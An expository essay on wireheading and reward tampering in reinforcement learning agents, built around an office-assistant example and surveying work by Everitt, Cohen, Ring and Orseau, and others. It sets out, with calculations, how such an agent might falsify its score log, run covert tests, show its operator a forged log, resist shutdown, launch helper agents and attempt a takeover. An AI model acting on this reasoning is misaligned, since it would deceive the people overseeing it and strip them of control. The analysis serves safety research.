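# Wireheading in pure reinforcement learning agents and the risk of early takeover

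## Reward, wireheading and the pure reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high numerical reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that walk, and language models. The reward represents what the engineers want done, and the method works as long as the reward rises and falls with how well the agent does it. Wireheading occurs when the agent takes control of the reward itself, for instance by overwriting a number in a computer's memory, and so gets a high reward without doing the work.

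Wireheading in a weak system is a fault for a programmer to repair. A much more capable agent could have a reason to prevent the repair and, at the extreme, to attempt a takeover, in which it gains enough control that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Whether it would try, and whether it would try early, while success was still uncertain, depends on what exactly it maximises, how far ahead it counts reward, and how much of the reward mechanism it can access.

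### The loop and the return

The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, picks an action and then receives a reward, which is a single number. The action also changes the environment, which can change the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that tended to earn more reward become more probable.

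One example is an AI office assistant that does jobs for a human operator, such as drafting a contract, reconciling accounts or repairing a program. After each job, the operator reviews the result and types a score from 0 to 1. The assistant's observations are the request and the files it reads, its actions are the text it writes and the commands it runs, and its reward is the score.

A good policy has to look past the next score, because what the assistant does today affects what it can earn tomorrow. The quantity that it maximises is therefore the return, a weighted sum of future rewards:

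G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the score for the current job, r₁ the score for the next job, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later scores. Suppose the assistant can either rush the current job or spend part of its time learning how the operator keeps her accounts. Rushing scores 0.7 now and 0.6 on each of the next two jobs. Learning scores 0.4 now and 0.9 on each of the next two. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.7 + 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.726 for rushing and 0.4 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.939 for learning, so the assistant does better to learn. With γ = 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the return is 0.934 for rushing and 0.751 for learning, so it does better to rush.

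Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. An assistant that scored 1 on every job forever would have a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If it scored 0.7 on every job, its return would be 7 or 70. A permanent rise from 0.7 to 1 therefore adds 3 to the return when γ = 0.9 and 30 when γ = 0.99, although the immediate gain is 0.3 in both cases.

The horizon is how far into the future the agent counts reward. It can be a sharp limit, such as the next five jobs, or discounting can make it gradual. A score twenty jobs away keeps about 12% of its weight when γ = 0.9 and about 82% when γ = 0.99. An episode is a unit of training, the stretch of actions that share one reward. In the office, it runs from when the assistant opens a job to when the operator scores it, and it may contain hundreds of commands. The horizon need not end when the episode does.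 An agent that counts only the current episode gains nothing from a change that will raise next month's scores, but one with a longer horizon may accept a poor score today to bring about that change.

### From the operator's opinion to the training update

The word "score" can refer to several things that usually match: how satisfied the operator is with the job, the number she types, the number a program stores in a log, and the number the training software later takes from the log to update the assistant's policy. On an ordinary day, she thinks the work deserves 0.8, types 0.8, and the update uses 0.8.

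Any of these links can fail while the others hold. She may type 0.8 out of politeness for work she privately rates 0.5. The log may record a 1 when she typed 0.8, or the training software may read the wrong file. Her satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to the quality of the work, since she can be pleased with a contract that has a loophole.

A coarser version of this division appears throughout the technical literature. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates intended rewards, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent receives. The reward process lies between the two. It includes an implemented reward function, typically a computer program that turns information about the world into a number, and a way to collect that information. It may also include a way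 for the user to update the function. In the office, the operator does much of the reward function's work herself. The results she reads are its inputs, and the number in the training update is the observed reward.

Whether an agent would edit the log depends on which of these numbers it maximises. If it maximised the logged number, it would edit the log even if the training software had stopped reading it. It would have no reason to do so if it maximised the typed score.

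### Wireheading and its neighbours

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with an electrode in the septal area of the brain would stimulate themselves. Everitt and colleagues relate that animals in such experiments kept pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) cites a human case from 1986. The name "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), where a "wirehead" is someone addicted to electric current fed straight into the brain's pleasure centre. AI researchers then borrowed the term for machines that hack their own reward channel.

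Reward hacking is the broad term in AI for obtaining high reward without doing what the designers intended. Wireheading is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent takes control of the process that produces or delivers its reward. The office assistant could do this by finding the score log and writing a 1 on every line, or by altering the logging program so that it records a 1 whatever the operator types. Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning agent that finds the memory address holding its reward and sets it to the highest value.

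An agent can exploit a badly written reward function without any such interference. Suppose the operator's firm tells her to score the assistant by the number of customer complaints it closes, and the assistant closes them without solving anything. She enters an accurate score and the log stores it correctly, but the scoring rule is flawed. Researchers often call this specification gaming. The usual example is a program meant to win a boat race that instead circled one spot, repeatedly collecting an incidental reward, and never headed for the finish line.

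The assistant could also feed the reward function false inputs. If it gives the operator a falsified test report and she believes it, she will honestly type a 1 for a program that does not run, even though her standard is sound and nobody has touched the log. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case, in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may simply close its eyes.

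Influence over the person who gives the feedback is harder to classify, because there is no sharp boundary between flattery and threats. The assistant might flatter the operator, or coach her over some months into a laxer idea of what a good job is. Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for cases where the agent influences how people train or update its reward function, and they mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already sway their users' emotions to generate more "likes". An operator who is flattered still decides the score, but if the assistant threatens her into typing a 1 every time, it has taken control of the process that produces its reward, which is wireheading on the definition above. Amodei and colleagues called wireheading particularly concerning when a human is in the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

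Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post written to sort out the confusion, reserves the word for direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm. Applied to the assistant, *Clarifying wireheading terminology* and two of the papers already mentioned give these labels:

| What the assistant does | Everitt and colleagues | Majha and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* |
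|---|---|---|---|
| Closes complaints unsolved because the rule counts closures | Gaming, which is outside reward tampering | Specification gaming | Specification gaming, or reward hacking |
| Shows the operator a doctored report | Input tampering | Wireheading | Input tampering |
| Rewrites the scoring program so that every job earns 1 | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Reward function tampering |
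| Overwrites the score in the log | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Coaches the operator into a laxer standard | Feedback tampering, a form of reward function tampering | No category | No category |

The match is inexact in places, because Majha and colleagues assume a programmed reward function with no person in the loop, but the same act can still have three names. The rest of the literature doesn't settle on one set of terms either. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists reward tampering and wireheading as two of its six categories. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead classifies exploits by whether a model learns them during training or produces them in deployment.

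These distinctions are partly a matter of vocabulary, but they also correspond to different fixes. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification of the task, while wireheading calls for a system whose agents cannot gain control of their reward signals. Rewriting the firm's rule about complaints would not stop the assistant from editing the log. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed reward signals, where designers must revise what they reward, from loosely constrained environments, where they must fix bugs and enforce limits they had left implicit. It concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment jointly define the task.

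Africa and Ting also offer a formal test. They assume the agent's reward depends on observations, and write O(o | s′, a) for the probability of observation o when action a has brought the world into state s′. An action is task-focused if O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′), meaning the action influences the observation only through the resulting state. Wireheading means choosing an action for which this equality fails, in order to exploit the difference. Repairing the program passes the test because the operator sees better results only through the improved program, whereas writing in the log fails because it raises the number whatever state the program is in.

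The test works only after somebody has decided what belongs to the task and what belongs to the measurement. The log is a file on a disk, so if "the state of the world" includes the log, editing it also changes the state. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two floor tiles hold the settings that determine whether a rock or a diamond earns +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the game starts with rocks earning the reward. Visiting a tile that represents the user corrects the settings, and standing on a settings tile flips that setting. The agent that earns the most reward sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

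There is nothing wrong with that within the game itself. It counts as tampering only because the designers regard those tiles as the reward function and assumed the agent would leave them alone and not walk around the user. Whether writing in the office score log is tampering also depends on what the designers intended, since an assistant whose job is to correct typing errors in the log has to write in it.

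### The pure reinforcement learning agent

A pure reinforcement learning agent chooses the actions it expects to bring the highest return, and values only that return. If the assistant were such an agent, the operator's satisfaction would matter to it only as a means to reward. It would bear her no ill will, and it would do excellent work as long as that was the best available way to get reward.

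The most exact version of the pure reinforcement learning agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have generated what it has received so far, and gives a program of length l the weight 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward across all those programs. No real computer could run AIXI in full, but researchers run approximations in small grid worlds.

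AIXI as Hutter defined it cannot wirehead. Majha and colleagues call it dualistic because its actions affect only the state of the world, and its reward arrives through a channel it cannot touch. They call an agent partially embedded if its actions can also affect its reward, its observations or its stored beliefs. Any assistant that runs on an actual computer is at least potentially partially embedded. Amodei and colleagues point out that even a reward as abstract as a board game score has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent that can act broadly enough could in principle tamper with it.

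"Reinforcement learning agent" has two meanings that are easily confused. Everitt and colleagues use the phrase for any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal, which is close to the pure agent. Engineers often use it for any system trained by reinforcement learning, whatever that system aims at. An assistant trained this way might aim at reward, at pleasing the operator, or at something less clearly defined.

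The pure agent is therefore an idealisation. It is useful because its definition, together with what it can reach and how far ahead it counts reward, lets us work out when it would tamper with its reward and when it would hold off. Whether any trained system fits that definition is an open question. The narrower question of behaviour is also unsettled. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes it as shown that models can hack their rewards, but finds that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under naturalistic conditions.

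## Why a reward maximiser would take over its own reward signal

The case for expecting a pure reinforcement learning agent to wirehead rests on four premises:

1. The agent has a model of where its reward comes from.
2. Its actions can affect that process.
3. Controlling the process would bring more reward than doing the task.
4. The agent picks whichever plan it expects to bring the highest return.

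Suppose all four are true of the office assistant. It averages a reward of 0.7 on honest work, and it knows that its reward is the number in the score log, a file it can edit. With γ = 0.99, honest work gives a return of 70, while a log with 1 on every line gives 100, provided nobody steps in. So the assistant edits the log. It is functioning as before, with the same goal of a high return, and has found an easier way to achieve it.

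By definition, a pure agent picks the plan with the highest return. The other premises are claims about what the agent knows, what it can reach and how much reward the task gives, and any of them can be false. The assistant would gain little by forging scores in the log if its operator typed 1 for everything. If the operator set very hard problems and marked them strictly, the assistant might average only 0.2, and each forged score would then gain it an extra 0.8 instead of 0.3.

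In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that a reinforcement learning agent's goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a goal people have. Engineers can arrange for reward to arrive only when the agent has done something they want, and the agent will then do it as a means to reward. If the agent becomes able to change this arrangement, it no longer has that reason to serve them. Dewey concluded that very capable agents of this kind would often act in ways that conflict with people's goals, and he proposed a different design that learns what to value.

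### The delusion box

AIXI's definition allows any computable environment, including one in which the agent's actions can alter its reward, so it does not guarantee the dualistic picture in which the reward channel is out of the agent's reach. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes such an environment. It consists of an inner environment, which contains the task, and a "delusion box" between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on the resulting observation before the agent receives it. This program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, and the inner environment receives no information about which program is running. In the office, the box would be a filter on the assistant's incoming data that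 the operator cannot inspect.

Ring and Orseau then asked which of four agents would use the box. All four follow the AIXI pattern, but they value different things.

| Agent | What it values | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward, from 0 to 1, that comes with each observation | Yes | It can set the reward to a constant 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, once and as early as possible, a goal defined by what it observes | Yes | It can feed itself the shortest run of observations that counts as success |
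| Prediction-seeking | Guessing its next observation correctly | Yes | It can feed itself a sequence that is easy to guess |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | No | Observations it makes up itself teach it nothing about the inner environment |

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it still manipulates its own inputs, because its success depends only on what it observes. If the office assistant's goal were to see a signed contract, a picture of one would be enough. The same weakness therefore affects any agent that values something it can forge at its own inputs.

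A reinforcement learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact, so it still sees the world accurately. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents that cheat have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose that accurate view. This leaves the reinforcement learning agent better placed to defend its control of the reward.

How sure must the reinforcement learning agent be that the box exists? Let P be the probability it gives to that, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since it brings 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn a perfect 1 in any world that has no box. Using the box comes out ahead when

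P > 1/(2 − r̄)

which is about 77% for an agent that averages 0.7 and about 56% for one that averages 0.2.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent is narrower than the table suggests. They claim only that a version that already knows the true environment will not use the box consistently, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

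### Two explanations of the same scores

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes reinforcement learning as giving an agent a dangerous incentive to gain power over its own reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) traces how ordinary experience might lead an agent to believe that controlling its reward is a shortcut to getting more of it, even if its designers had only ever rewarded it for good work.

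In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains a thought experiment in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that perfectly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and at least two models fit everything it has observed: a distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which it equals the number in the camera's image.

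The office assistant faces the same choice. On its distal model, reward equals the operator's satisfaction with the job, and on its proximal model, reward equals the number entered in the log. If her satisfaction is 0.8 and she enters 0.8 in the log, both models predict a reward of 0.8. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other, so a thousand jobs like this leave the assistant as undecided as it was at the start. More careful scoring would not help, because the more faithfully the operator records her satisfaction, the less the data can distinguish the two models.

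A typing error could help the assistant distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose she is delighted with a job, types 0.3 by mistake and then writes to thank the assistant. The assistant receives 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that her satisfaction determines its reward. A capable agent can also create such a mismatch deliberately. In Cohen's example, the agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Similarly, the assistant could do a job badly enough to be rated 0.4, change the entry to 0.9 before the training software reads it, and see what reward it receives.

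A reward of 0.9 would show that the distal model is wrong, because it predicted 0.4. The assistant would learn much less from a reward of 0.4. Reward may follow satisfaction, or the training software may be reading a backup copy of the log, which a second experiment could check. The proximal model is a family of models, one for each link in the chain between the operator's opinion and the training update. An experiment can rule out one link in favour of another, but it can never show that reward follows satisfaction alone, because reward always reaches the agent as some physical signal. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

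The experiment doesn't change the assistant's goal of getting the highest return, but it does change its beliefs about what produces that return. Pleasing the operator, which previously seemed to be a possible cause of reward, now seems to be an inefficient way of getting a high number into the log.

One of the interviewers at Hear This Idea suggested that the designers might teach the agent the difference by staging mismatches themselves and telling it to disregard them. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to mark the false rewards, such as a button, and that a slightly amended proximal model would then fit, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. In the office example, the amended model would be "the number in the log, unless the operator has marked it void". Each such exception makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and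 Cohen thought it worth studying whether designers could make it so complicated that an agent would never take it seriously.

### When the experiment is worth its cost

The assistant will run the experiment only if it expects to come out ahead. Let p be the probability it gives to the proximal model, and suppose that the experiment uses up one whole job, on which it would otherwise have scored 0.7. If the proximal model turns out to be right, the assistant can write a 1 for every later job and gain 0.3 each time. With discounting, all the jobs after the current one count for γ/(1 − γ) times as much as a single job now, so the total gain is 0.3γ/(1 − γ). If the proximal model turns out to be wrong, the assistant goes back to honest work and has lost 0.7. The experiment pays when

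p × 0.3γ/(1 − γ) > 0.7

| Discount factor γ | Gain if the proximal model is right | Lowest p at which the experiment pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | None |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 2.4% |
| 0.999 | 299.7 | 0.23% |

An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore test an idea it thinks is almost certainly false. Ring and Orseau's formula gives a much higher threshold of 77% because using the box is then guaranteed to have the higher expected reward, even if, in a world without the box, trying to use it earned nothing and honest work earned the maximum. If the agent can try the hack once and then return to work, the threshold falls to 2.4% for an assistant with the same average score and γ = 0.99.

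In Cohen's contrasting example, an agent should not bother to test two rival hypotheses if one looks a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards.

### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues reach their conclusion from six assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents, which run roughly as follows:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
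2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the distal model against the proximal one cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. The achievement that matters here is lasting control of the reward.
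6. The agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The assumptions about achievement and winning concern whether the agent could keep control of its reward against people who wanted it back. They don't explain why the agent would want that control.

That explanation first requires the agent to form hypotheses about reward. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game guessing what earns points and testing its guesses. He argues that much economically valuable work is similar, because a worker has to find out on the job what counts as success. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) gives partial theoretical support by showing that any agent able to generalise to multi-step, goal-directed tasks must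 have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance requires a more accurate model. But the assistant might be able to do its tasks with a model that covers contracts and ledgers and leaves out the score log. Some researchers also deny that trained agents aim at reward, which is an objection to treating them as pure agents.

The assumption that a highly capable agent will plan rationally is harder to dispute, though it isn't guaranteed to hold. Cohen has designed an agent to violate it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

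The argument depends mostly on the agent having no strong bias and giving up little to run the test. In the calculation above, the first condition determines p, and the second determines how large a sacrifice p has to justify. Both vary with the agent's situation. Cohen accepts that a chess program would probably not meet the first condition, and that an agent interested only in its next few rewards would not meet the second, because even a short experiment takes up a large share of the time it cares about.

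### A wireheading agent in a gridworld

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In its wireheading demonstration, an agent that plans six steps ahead searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a blue tile that modifies the agent's sensors. After the agent visits this tile once, every observation carries the largest reward the program can handle, about 10¹⁶.

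The agent explores normally at first. Once the blue tile is within six steps, it stops searching for the dispenser and goes straight to the tile. After that, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent no longer does anything useful.

Much of this outcome comes from the design of the maze. Aslanides put the tile there, made a single visit change the rewards permanently, and set the new reward so high that a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it for a single step would still be worth about ten million. The agent heads for the tile before it has ever stood on it, so its model of the maze must already include what the tile does. Nobody in the maze can switch the agent off or restore its sensors. The demonstration illustrates how a planner behaves when it knows about the shortcut, can reach it and will gain from it. Aslanides makes no larger claim for it, and remarks that wireheading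 is rational almost by definition for a reinforcement learner.

### Undiscovered hacks, costly tests and stubborn priors

An agent can miss a shortcut that would have increased its reward. The agent in the maze behaved just like one with no opportunity to cheat until the blue tile came within range. Even unlimited computing power does not guarantee that an agent will find such a shortcut. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes in its survey of the theory that AIXI does not explore enough to be sure of acting optimally in the long run. A bad prior can also leave AIXI performing poorly indefinitely.

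In another of Aslanides's experiments, the agent starts in a corner with a strong, false belief that the neighbouring squares are traps. It would lose 5 points per step for ever in a trap, but it loses only 1 point per step by waiting, so it waits and never finds out that the maze contains no traps. An assistant equally convinced that touching the log would get it shut down would leave the log alone for the same reason, and would never collect the evidence that might change that belief.

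However, an agent could also learn how its reward is recorded without trial and error. An assistant whose job includes repairing programs could come across the code that writes the score log and learn from it where the score is stored, and possibly which program reads it next. The maze agent's ignorance is therefore weak evidence that a well-read agent would be ignorant too.

A test can also lose the assistant much more than the reward from one job. Suppose the operator notices the altered entry with probability q and shuts the assistant down, which ends all its reward. With γ = 0.99 and an average reward of 0.7 per job, leaving the log alone is worth 70. Running the experiment is worth (1 − q)(69.3 + 29.7p), where 69.3 is the value of honest work from the next job onwards and 29.7 is the extra gain if the proximal model is right. For the experiment to be worth more than leaving the log alone,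 p must be above about 4.7% if q is 1%, and above about 29% if q is 10%. Once q passes roughly 29%, the experiment is worth less at any value of p.

Close supervision can deter an agent from even finding out what its reward depends on. It also gives the agent a reason to look for an experiment that the operator would not notice. Cohen expects that a brilliant agent will usually find one that sacrifices little reward. This is more plausible for an assistant with a shell, a file system and hundreds of commands per job than for a chess program that can only choose among about twenty moves.

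The agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, may also favour the model its designers intended. We can use AIXI's weighting, which halves with every extra bit of program length, to calculate how strong that preference would have to be to prevent the one-job experiment. If the assistant weighted its hypotheses this way and the proximal model took five bits more to write down than the distal one, p would be about 3%. Ignoring any risk that the operator notices, we would then expect an assistant with γ = 0.99 to run the experiment. With six extra bits, p falls to about 1.5%, and it would not. An assistant with γ = 0.999 would still run the experiment at eight extra bits but not at nine. Even an assistant that gave full weight to the next million jobs would not run it at nineteen extra bits, which is less information than three letters of ordinary text take up.

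A modest difference in complexity can thus outweigh a very long horizon, which supports Cohen's judgement about chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a short hypothesis for a program that has only encountered chess positions. The proximal alternative would take far more than nineteen extra bits, because it has to describe a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game and stores the result in memory.

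The same reasoning is much less reassuring about the office assistant, which already needs to represent files, programs and people to do its work. Once it has those concepts, specifying "the number in the log" takes little more information than specifying "how satisfied she is", and may take less. Neural networks also have no explicit list of programs with a weight for each, so nobody can simply look up such a bias in a trained system.

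An accident may overturn even a strong bias towards the distal model, without the assistant tampering with anything. Suppose the assistant starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the distal model, which is too lopsided for any experiment to be worth running at γ = 0.99. Then a fault fills the log with 1s, whatever the operator types. She complains about two bad jobs, but the assistant receives full reward for both. If, under the distal model, each job independently had only a 1% chance of such a mismatch, each mismatch multiplies the odds in favour of the proximal model by 100. After two jobs, the assistant is 10 to 1 in favour of the proximal model.

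## Why holding the signal could mean disempowering people

Suppose the office assistant has run its experiment, found that its reward is whatever number the score log contains, and written a 1 on every line. It receives the highest possible reward at every step, and the operator has not yet noticed. If the assistant does nothing further, the firm has lost a useful tool and can restore the log from a backup. If it acts to keep the log unchanged, the operator becomes an obstacle because she is the person most likely to correct the log.

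### The value of a captured signal

Let q be the probability, at each step, that people take the signal back. Assume for now that they then shut the assistant down, so it never receives reward again. Let V be the return it expects while it holds the signal. It receives r_max, the highest possible reward, straight away. With probability 1 − q it still holds the signal at the next step, where it again expects V, discounted by γ. So V = r_max + γ(1 − q)V, which rearranges to

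V = r_max / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With r_max = 1, this gives:

| Discount factor γ | q = 5% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 17 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

An assistant with γ = 0.99 and a risk q = 5% of losing the signal at each step can multiply its return nearly sixfold by removing that risk. Most of the gain comes from the first reductions in risk. Cutting q from 5% to 0.1% adds 74 to the return, and cutting it from 0.1% to zero adds only 9. At a risk of one in a million per step, perfect security would add about 0.01. Agents with longer horizons can tolerate less risk, because interference halves the value of the signal when q is roughly 1 − γ, which is 1% for γ = 0.99 and 0.1% for γ = 0.999.

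The result also depends on what people do after they regain the signal. If the operator only restores the log and returns the assistant to honest work worth 70, the captured signal is worth about 75 at q = 5%, and perfect security adds 25 instead of 83. The threat of shutdown therefore gives an agent that already holds the signal more reason to resist. But the same threat might have stopped it from seizing the signal. At q = 1%, the signal is worth 50, which is less than the 70 from honest work, so the assistant would have little reason to seize it unless it expected to lower q.

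### Going quiet or standing guard

Some people who discuss wireheading online expect the agent to stop interacting with the world. They argue that a reward maximiser has no preference about how its return is computed, so it will replace the whole calculation with the largest number the machine can store, after which no action can increase its return. Others expect it to tape down the reward button and then stop anyone from removing the tape.

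These predictions fit different agents. The assistant as described so far predicts the rewards it will receive under each plan. Every reward since the hack has been 1, but the assistant still predicts a lower return if the operator restores the log than if she can't, so it still has a basis for choosing between plans.

An agent that values the number its own planning software assigns to a plan would gain by overwriting that number with the maximum. Every plan, including plans for self-defence, would then get the same number, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. The objection that a reward stuck at its maximum leaves an agent unable to plan is correct about this agent. A pure reinforcement learning agent that foresaw this result would avoid it, because breaking its planner would add no reward to the log and would leave it unable to protect the reward already there.

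The objection also has some merit for a simple learner that has no model of the future and only repeats whatever has earned more reward than usual. If every action earns 1, training doesn't favor any action over another. The learner would keep its old habits and wouldn't learn to guard the log, at least until somebody interfered and its reward fell.

The idle agent in Aslanides's maze settles nothing here, because it had nothing to defend against.

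Ring and Orseau show that, in one special case, a reinforcement learning agent will protect its own code. They place the code inside the environment, where it can be changed, and allow it only two forms. It can be the original agent or a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets its own reward to 0. Once the original agent has used its delusion box, its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it maximises reward by doing whatever best preserves the code, just as an agent built only to survive would. The argument assumes that the agent already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

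An agent that wants to survive does not necessarily want to take over. Ring and Orseau argue that a survival agent can become timid: if it comes to believe that an action deletes its code for a step, it may never try that action again, even long after the danger has gone. They also list several ways a goal-seeking agent might reach safety, including hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats. The office assistant could show the operator an ordinary-looking log while the training software reads a forged one. This deception would lower q and leave her in charge of everything else.

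### The fortress argument

*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news article about the 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues, gives a reason such modest measures might not be enough. In its example, an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smiling person glues a photograph of one over the lens. The article likens this to heroin addiction, except that the agent's reasoning remains intact. The agent could therefore plan competently to keep the photograph in place, and might eliminate anyone who could remove it.

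Cohen goes further and argues that people would be in danger even if they posed no threat to the signal. More energy would always let the agent protect its sensors better, he argues, so it would never stop adding to its "fortress". According to the article, it would spend an extraordinary amount of energy guarding against even the remote possibility of a comet strike. The agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving them none to grow food.

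In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen writes that to kill everyone, the agent would first have to withstand every attempt to shut it off, including attempts with conventional weapons. He thinks this would require taking over strategically important infrastructure. He makes no such claim about human-level AI, though he says it might help to build something more advanced. The percentage in the title is based on his personal credences for the various routes to survival, so it is only as reliable as they are. He deliberately tilted them towards optimism, and they add up to at most 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe.

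Cohen also doubts that an off switch would help for long. An agent clever enough to hide its plan until people were powerless would also make sure the plan still worked if it was disconnected, for instance by launching a helper agent. People could then turn off the original and still face a powerful system whose only goal was to secure the reward channel of a computer that might no longer be running. Cohen's scenario goes further than Ring and Orseau's model, in which an agent earns nothing once something else has replaced it. An agent would want such a helper if it counts rewards that arrive while it is off; otherwise, it would want one only if the helper could switch it back on.

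### Small gains and risky fights

Reward in these examples cannot exceed 1 per step, and the table shows that the gains from protection shrink quickly. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a hazard of one in a billion per step lowers the return by about 0.00001. It may seem absurd that an agent would starve humanity to gain so little reward.

A pure agent, however, gives no weight to humanity's interests, so it will pursue even a minute gain in reward if doing so loses it no reward. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it can still do better by becoming more certain that there are ten. The modest target, like a ceiling on reward, limits what the agent can gain but doesn't give it a reason to stop.

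Only a risk to the reward itself can give the agent a reason to stop. Suppose a takeover attempt removes all interference if it succeeds and gets the assistant shut down if it fails. The attempt is worth making only if the chance of success exceeds the current value of the signal divided by its value at q = 0. For γ = 0.99, this threshold is 17% when q is 5%, 50% when q is 1%, and 91% when q is 0.1%. At q = 1%, the threshold is 92% for an agent with γ = 0.9 and only 9% for one with γ = 0.999. Agents therefore have the most reason to gamble when they look far ahead and their hold on the signal is insecure. This comparison assumes that the agent must choose now between fighting and carrying on as before, and it changes if the agent can wait.

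How far the agent expands its defenses depends on a similar trade-off. If seizing another power station carried a one-in-a-million chance of permanently losing the signal, the expected loss would be 0.0001. That is ten times what the agent would gain by removing a one-in-a-billion hazard, so it would leave the power station alone. Diminishing returns can therefore stop the expansion once acquiring more resources is riskier than the dangers they would guard against.

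The agent may also need people to maintain its hardware. Suppose hardware faults and power cuts carry a 1% risk of ending its reward at each step while human technicians keep the machines running, and a 5% risk without them. If people add a 0.1% risk of interference, the signal is worth about 48 with people around and 17 without them. Getting rid of people would therefore be a bad mistake until the agent could do its own maintenance.

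Cohen assumes that the agent can beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game, which removes most of these restraints. Such an agent could take the power station at almost no risk, and presumably could also run it. Cohen defines dangerously advanced AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and says that the assumption amounts to treating "dangerous AI" as a coherent concept. The argument that guarding a signal leads to extinction is much more persuasive for an agent like that than for one that could lose, or that still relies on a human electrician.

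### Clocks and brief hacks

An agent that can change its reward may also be able to change how it counts time. Its return is a sum over future steps, so it might set its step counter to the end and record full reward for every skipped step, leaving no future reward to protect. This works if the agent values a stored total and has a fixed final step. An agent that values each reward as it arrives would gain nothing from falsifying the counter.

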